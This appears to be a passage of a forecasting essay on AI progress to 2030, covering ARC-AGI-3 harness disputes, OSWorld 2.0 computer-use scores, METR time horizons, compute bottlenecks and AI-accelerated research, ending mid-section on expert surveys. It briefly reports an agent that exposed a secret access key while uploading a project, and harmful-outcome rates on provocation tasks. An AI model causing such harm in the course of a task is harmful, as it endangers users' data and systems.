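No leading model scored above 0.50% in the launch results in the foundation's April paper. The first version of the rules was stricter and used the second-best of ten human players as the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows how scores rose in the months after launch. The standard harness treats every model the same way, while a provider adapter uses the memory features a company designed for its own model. Faisal (2026) reported the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on a small technology news site.

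| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found two causes in the standard harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the conversation once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model had access to at most the last 42 or so grids, while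 some games run to hundreds.

OpenAI then tested Sol on the 25 public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this result with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score came from the harder private games. Even with the standard harness, Sol did much better on the public games than on the private ones.

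François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. He said testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness that is built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. Scores may not be comparable if companies use different settings, but he considered this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

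The foundation therefore tested Astra in both ways. By then the standard harness let a model carry forward notes it selected, while the adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and used compaction. The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. With reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably comes from how it handles the game's history. The foundation didn't test the two features separately.

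The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. A forecaster measuring a trend should use one harness throughout. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and explained the change of harness in a footnote. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase for two models released in the same year.

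Astra's efficiency surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes and found that it had invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This is good evidence that it worked out the rules of each game instead of trying moves until something happened.

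The 99.9% run was still expensive, at about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

ARC Prize says that Astra's results don't show AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the foundation acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Toby Walsh writes in Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

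The games are also a poor test of sight. They look visual to a person, but the software sends each grid to the model as text made up of numbers. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in recognising objects in those numbers. The foundation thinks this is not the main obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when it used a harness from researchers at Duke University. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes the opposite view. The Duke result doesn't rule this out, because the harness let the model run Python code on earlier grids, and code can pick out objects that the model might miss. The same harness left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another game.

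### Computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can finish office work on a real desktop. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, reading the amounts from receipts, matching them with emails and bank records, and finding the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent has to do. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

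The earlier version of OSWorld had become too easy to be very informative. Its tasks took people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an updated edition. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model completed only 20.6% of the tasks, which was the best result in the June paper.

This figure counts only tasks that the agent completed in full. At the end of each task, software checks the state of the computer against a list of about 27 checkpoints, all of which the agent must satisfy for full completion. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on partial credit, which is the average share of checkpoints satisfied. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* plots full-completion scores, but the 72.6% that OpenAI reported for Astra is partial credit.

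The two measures can differ widely because a single mistake can fail a whole task. If an agent had an independent 97.5% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, it would average 97.5% in partial credit but complete only about half of its tasks. An expense claim with one wrong amount gets most of the partial credit, but an accounts department would send it back.

The table combines the June results with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a website that tracks scores.

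| System | Full completion | Partial credit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | June version, all tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June version, all tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 70.2% | August version, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August version, offline tasks only; OpenAI's own test |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own test; the company helped to create the benchmark |
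| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version; Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading |

OpenAI's launch table doesn't give Astra's rate of full completion. Simular's agent earned almost the same partial credit and fully completed 28% of the tasks, while Fable 5.1 fully completed 42% under different conditions. If Astra's rate is in this range, more than half of its attempts contained at least one error. Agents have clearly improved since June, but the differences in test conditions make it hard to measure by how much.

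Two annotators independently completed each task before it entered the benchmark, so people can do these tasks. But this doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would get every checkpoint right. People make mistakes in expense claims too, so 100% may be too high a standard for human-level performance.

People are no longer faster than models. Astra took 40 minutes per task, less than half the median of 1.6 hours for people, although its time came from a simulation on a slightly different set of tasks. Cost was a bigger problem in June, when Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt. It completed one task in five, so each completed task cost about $350.

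In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. OpenAI says Astra has improved at several of these things, such as following changed instructions and asking questions when the answer matters, but a single partial score isn't enough to confirm that.

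Tests of computer use only partly measure vision. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code, files and direct commands to other software, with little use of the screen. Researchers can encourage this further, as in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), where the agent could run shell commands as well as click. The AI model behind the agent also played the user and helped grade the work. For both reasons, its scores are not directly comparable with those of systems that only use the screen.

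### Sight and video

Two results from OpenAI's launch page show more directly how well Astra reads images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or icon in a screenshot of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. In another test, models transcribe printed sheet music for string quartets. The result rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect transcription. OpenAI ran these tests itself and gives no human baseline, but such large gains between successive models suggest that models were quickly getting better at reading images precisely in 2026.

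Precise work with shapes was harder for earlier models. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks depend on exact layout or geometry, such as rebuilding an object in the design program FreeCAD. GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% in partial credit on these tasks, and Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in an earlier smartphone agent, which could identify the right button but still fail because it slightly misjudged the button's position.

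It is less clear whether the newest models are still weak at tasks people find easy. In the tests Khoja and Hiscott collected in 2025, models were well behind people at spatial reasoning and close to chance at intuitive physics. OpenAI's launch table doesn't include either test. A model that can transcribe a string quartet may still be unable to tell whether a stack of boxes will fall over, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a model with expert image skills also has the simple ones.

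Games provide some evidence of how well models use vision over longer periods. OpenAI reports that Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from images alone. Sol also beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ended, so it is unlikely to have memorised a solution. Both games mostly pause until the player acts, so neither shows whether a model can follow a scene that keeps changing. OSWorld 2.0 tests this in only six of its 108 tasks, in which something on the screen moves between the screenshot and the click.

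### Physical work

A robot or a car has to operate in surroundings that keep changing while its model computes the next action. It also has to deal with weight, friction and objects that break, none of which affects an agent filling in a form. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0 are therefore very weak evidence that a model can do physical work.

Developers use vision-language-action models to apply multimodal training to robots. These models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink", and output movements. To learn whether such a robot has a general skill, testers have to put it in a home or workplace it has never seen. A robot that clears the table in its training kitchen may depend on the height of that table or the shape of those plates. Testers should also count how often a person has to step in, because an edited video of a successful attempt leaves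 this out.

Driverless taxis show that machines can do at least one kind of skilled physical work without a person at the controls. Their operators limit where and in what conditions they may drive, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. A taxi can replace a paid driver within its domain, but this doesn't answer Yann LeCun's objection that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. The taxis are also specialised systems, so their success shows little about whether a general multimodal model could drive a car, and even less about whether it could repair one.

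### From a test score to a job

A model may score well on a test because it was trained for it. Keeping the questions private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the tests' usual code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had given it that code.

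Similar doubts apply to ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below its predecessor when one game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit a model that had trained on games of the same type. Witness is only one benchmark and can't show what Anthropic used for training, but the results are a reason to test Astra, which had a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, on unfamiliar games by other designers.

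A specialised system can also do well without being general. A small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture won a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, scoring 12.58% on a few games that the foundation had kept hidden. The leading general models scored below 1% on the full test the following March. The research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The score of a system built for these games mostly reflects its designers' skill. A high score is better evidence of general ability if the developer did nothing to prepare the model for the test, but outsiders usually can't verify this.

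Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can grade. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, often after learning the relevant profession from online tutorials. The designers removed tasks that remained ambiguous, which makes the scores more reliable, but a large part of many jobs is deciding what an ambiguous request means. Real work also lasts longer than two hours, and employees have to remember what a client said a month ago.

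Employers care about the damage a worker does as well as the tasks completed. On OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a project as requested but exposed a secret access key. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke harmful behaviour, Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, down from 22.0% for Sol. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, but an agent that caused harm in one task out of a thousand would still do so about once a week if it handled 150 tasks a day without supervision. Ten such agents would together cause harm more than once a day.

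Axios cautioned at Astra's launch that nobody yet knew how well it would do advanced work in the real world without critical errors. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reportedly scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged it to be more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly continued to use Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that test scores and usefulness can diverge.

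The gains from Sol to Astra were also uneven across tests of professional work. The score on AutomationBench, a workflow test, more than doubled from Sol's 18.1%. The score on Agents' Last Exam, which has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, rose by less than six points from 53.6%. If a lack of skill at learning unfamiliar games were the main thing limiting models' performance at work, the score on Agents' Last Exam should have risen much more.

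## Extrapolating measured trends to 2030

Benchmark scores are hard to project because they stop at 100%, and the best ARC-AGI-3 score was close to that limit within about six months. METR's time horizon has no such limit because it is measured in human working time, which can range from a one-minute job to, in principle, a one-year project. Many forecasts of AGI before 2030 simply extend METR's series.

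### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and software can check the result. The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.
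2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which one can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours has a k of about 0.83. The same curve gives it a 36% chance of success on a 32-hour task and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and because small flaws in the tasks would distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that a model with a long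 50% horizon may be far from the reliability that some jobs need.

A horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and an agent usually finishes the ones it can do several times faster than a person. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

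| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | A few seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | A few minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Over 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and the model solved nearly all the shorter ones. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing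 tasks.

On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

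### Three doubling times from one series

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates, including the one 80,000 Hours uses, put the recent doubling time at about four months. One fit that METR published in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, gave 89 days for the period since 2024. At these three rates, the horizon grows about 3-fold, 8-fold and 17-fold a year.

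Most of the difference comes from the choice of period. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A fit that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. Short periods contain few models, so one unusually good release can change the slope. METR's January update re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and some of the older ones were no longer available to test.

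The faster growth is probably partly real. 80,000 Hours attributes it to reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that a program can check. Most tasks in METR's suite are of this kind.

Two re-analyses help to separate the real change from flaws in the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a projected date by five to eight months. Over several years, the doubling time affects the projected date much more. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which the published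 data can't rule out.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. With data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o3, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from the scale. This can't explain the growth between o3 and Opus 4.6, which was entirely above that range. The horizon grew from under two hours to 12 in ten months, doubling in a little under four months.

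The slower trend has also failed as a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra noted that it implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

### From a doubling time to a date

The projection uses the formula for steady exponential growth:

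H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. Suppose the target is a task that would take a person a working year of 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167, which takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, it would reach the target in about 30 months (mid-2028) if it doubles every four months, or in 52 months (mid-2030) if it doubles every seven.

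For an 80% success rate, the starting point is about 3.1 hours in May 2026. The table also includes an easier target, a working month of 167 hours.

| Start | Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% | One month | 3.8 | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 12 hours at 50% | One year | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
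| 3.1 hours at 80% | One month | 5.7 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% | One year | 9.3 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

The dates range from early 2027 to late 2031, though every row comes from the same measurements. Changing the target from month-long to year-long tasks adds 14 months if the doubling time is four months and 25 months if it is seven. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 11 or 16 months. A forecaster who is sure of the trend could therefore put the date before or after 2030 by choosing the task length and success rate, and the trend gives no reason to prefer one choice.

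None of these targets is AGI under the usual definitions. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its timings come from people with little background in the project, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks cover only a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

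### Horizons outside the software suite

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The data were weaker than in the main series because METR had only summary results for many benchmarks. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, though the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

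For multimodal models, the important comparison is with computer use. In June 2026, the best software horizons were above 12 hours, but two leading models still failed most of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people under 45 minutes. A field whose horizon is a hundredth as long as software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If it grows at the same rate as software, it will reach today's software level in a little over two years if horizons double every four months, or in nearly four years if they double every seven.

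Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the extrapolations fail even within software and AI research. He uses records of real work that staff at AI companies gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the agents handled tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected people who know a project to be up to ten times faster than its own testers, which would explain only part of the gap.

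A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate, if performance on real work improves as fast as performance on benchmarks. Naam thinks it improves much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, provides data for checking this. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

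If METR's kind of curve is drawn through each month's two points, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling time of a year and a half. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far beyond the published ranges. They suggest that Naam is right about reliability, but that the 50% horizon is growing at a rate not far from METR's trend. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder tasks as the models improved, in which case the records understate the progress.

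### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from the results of many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model at the same time, so researchers can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index also remains useful when AI models approach the maximum score on one benchmark, because harder benchmarks can still distinguish between them.

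Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a rule of thumb that Naam mentions, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. These rates therefore imply a doubling every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to the recent METR readings. This only partly confirms those readings, because the rule comes from models METR had already measured and both series rely heavily on similar tasks.

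Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The index is less useful than the time horizon for predicting when AGI will arrive. Nobody has said what score would count as AGI. The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the differences between them, and a ten-point gap has no direct meaning outside it.

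### Can the inputs keep growing?

The measured trends depend on growth in computing power and research effort. 80,000 Hours expects that growth to slow after about 2030, unless AI is good enough by then to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research. The organization expects the outcome to be decided between about 2028 and 2032.

Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make the same amount of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, they increase "effective" compute about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 250,000 in five years, roughly the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and developers would reach another increase of that size around 2028.

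**Money.** Epoch's figures, which the charity cites, attribute 2.5-fold yearly growth in training compute to higher spending and 1.3-fold to faster chips. The charity adds another factor of 1.3 for chips better suited to AI. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Training runs a hundred times larger than companies could do in 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. AI revenue was about $100 billion a year in autumn 2026 and had grown 5.5-fold in 2026. At that rate it would pass $10 trillion a year in under three years. If it tripled each year instead, it would take a little over four. But $10 trillion is almost a tenth of the world's economic output, so revenue growth would have to slow soon after that, whatever AI can do.

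**Chips.** Production of AI chips was able to grow quickly because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved capacity from mobile phones. AI chips already take about half of its most advanced capacity, so one more doubling would use up the rest. After that, growth would depend on new factories and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines they need. The charity thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by about 50% a year, compared with a recent three- to fivefold increase each year.

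If companies keep buying AI chips at the current rate, the chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would need 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price, but they would still have to wait for power stations to be approved and built.

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage of text in mathematics and code, where models can train on their own answers once these are confirmed correct. Experiments on mixed training data found that images and video do little to replace text. Training models to control robots or carry out long office projects requires records of real attempts, which some critics think will take years of real-world use to collect.

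Each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs ever more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. The charity expects this growth to last until about 2030 and then slow.

80,000 Hours estimates that a slowdown in computing power growth alone would stretch two years' worth of progress to three to five years. If the pace halved from January 2029, the date when models can complete one-year tasks with 80% success would move from mid-2029 to the end of that year, assuming four months per doubling. At seven months per doubling, it would move from late 2031 to mid-2034. The bottlenecks therefore matter greatly only if the four-month trend is wrong.

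The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours lists among the sceptics of AGI before 2030, expects progress to slow appreciably sooner, from 2027. One reason to agree is that the rise of reinforcement learning was partly a one-time change. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and uses most of it now. If its share rose from 1% to 50% over two years while total compute grew fourfold each year, compute for reinforcement learning would have grown about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that growth falls to fourfold a year, even with no shortage of money or chips. If the four-month doubling time depended on the faster growth, it should lengthen.

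The charity accepts that reinforcement learning will now grow only as fast as total compute. It replies that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two, usually because researchers looked for one when the last began to run out. In August 2025 the essay's author forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier in September 2026. That underestimate is a reason for some caution about predicted limits. But the slowdown Ord expects has hardly had time to appear, so it is too early to tell which side is right.

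The claim that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows doesn't include a probability for each outcome. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30% chance of a later arrival before 2036 and a 30% chance of everything else. It says these estimates can change by 25 percentage points from day to day.

### From biological anchors to the AI Futures model

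Structural models estimate a date from the causes of progress. The best-known early example is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford them, given falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. She based the number of calculations on several comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood (about 10²⁴ calculations) to the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history (about 10⁴¹). Combining them, she reached a median date of about 2050, which she revised in 2022 to about 2040.

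The model's main weakness is that its two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if effective compute grows twelvefold every year, getting from the lowest anchor to the highest takes almost 16 years. The charity estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the lowest anchor, and it was nowhere near transformative. The anchors gave forecasters a way to reason about compute when AI systems could do little worth measuring, but measured performance is a better starting point now that systems can do hours of skilled work.

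The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds its model on such measurements. In the model, computing power and research labour produce better algorithms, which combine with more computing power to produce more capable AI. The time horizon helps determine when AI becomes an *automated coder*, able to replace a company's entire programming staff. The model then adds AI's work to the research labour and repeats the calculation. Later stages also depend on an estimate of how well AI chooses which experiments to run. The model assumes that growth in computing power gradually slows.

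As of October 2026, 80,000 Hours summarised the group's forecast as an automated coder around 2027–2030, followed one to three years later by AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Together, these ranges put the more capable AI in 2028–2033, so it would arrive before 2030 only if the automated coder came early in its range. In November, the group moved towards the early end, forecasting a fully automated research staff in 2027.

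The model's assumptions are more explicit than those behind a line on a chart, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see how the forecast changes. The forecast is also sensitive to the assumption with the least data, which is how much research speeds up when coding improves. The group estimates that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that they will be 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continues. If coding is half of a researcher's work and the other half doesn't speed up, even a twentyfold gain in coding makes the researcher only 1.9 times as productive.

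### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can accelerate its own progress only if it speeds up research faster than further progress gets harder. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI double the speed of research, the next one takes three-quarters as long, and progress accelerates. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI itself does the research. If each doubling raises the speed by only 20%, the next one takes 25% longer. Research also has to wait for experiments to finish and for chips to run them on, so it can't accelerate without limit.

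The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

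If growth in the time horizon sped up as much as this index, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two, and models could complete the one-year task with 80% success around the beginning of 2028. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

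The result surprised people who follow the field closely. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Forecasts of slow progress have often been too low.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to verify but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas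 and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as an explanation, but it makes the 80% figure harder to accept without the redacted evidence.

OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. Its internal index grew only 17% faster than Epoch's general trend, although its researchers use agents heavily. By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day, and the median respondent to a staff survey would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's specialists told the company that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and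 GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ixbt.com.

AI can make individuals much more productive while their company gains only modestly. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold would only double total output if the other 45% took as long as before. To go much further, AI has to take over the remaining work, which includes choosing research directions and judging uncertain results. In METR's new tests, models were weakest at this kind of judgment. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers still thought he was better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all sure that this would last.

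## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Anyone who extrapolates a trend has to choose which trend to follow and guess how long it will last. Surveys collect that judgement from hundreds or thousands of people who know the field. The best-known ones give median dates in the 2040s or later, well after the dates company heads give. But researchers in a single survey have given dates more than half a century apart for two events that sound almost identical.

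### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round. Katja Grace, who leads the project, and her colleagues write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

Their main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the third round, says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question asks respondents to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also asks them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that no major disruption holds science back.

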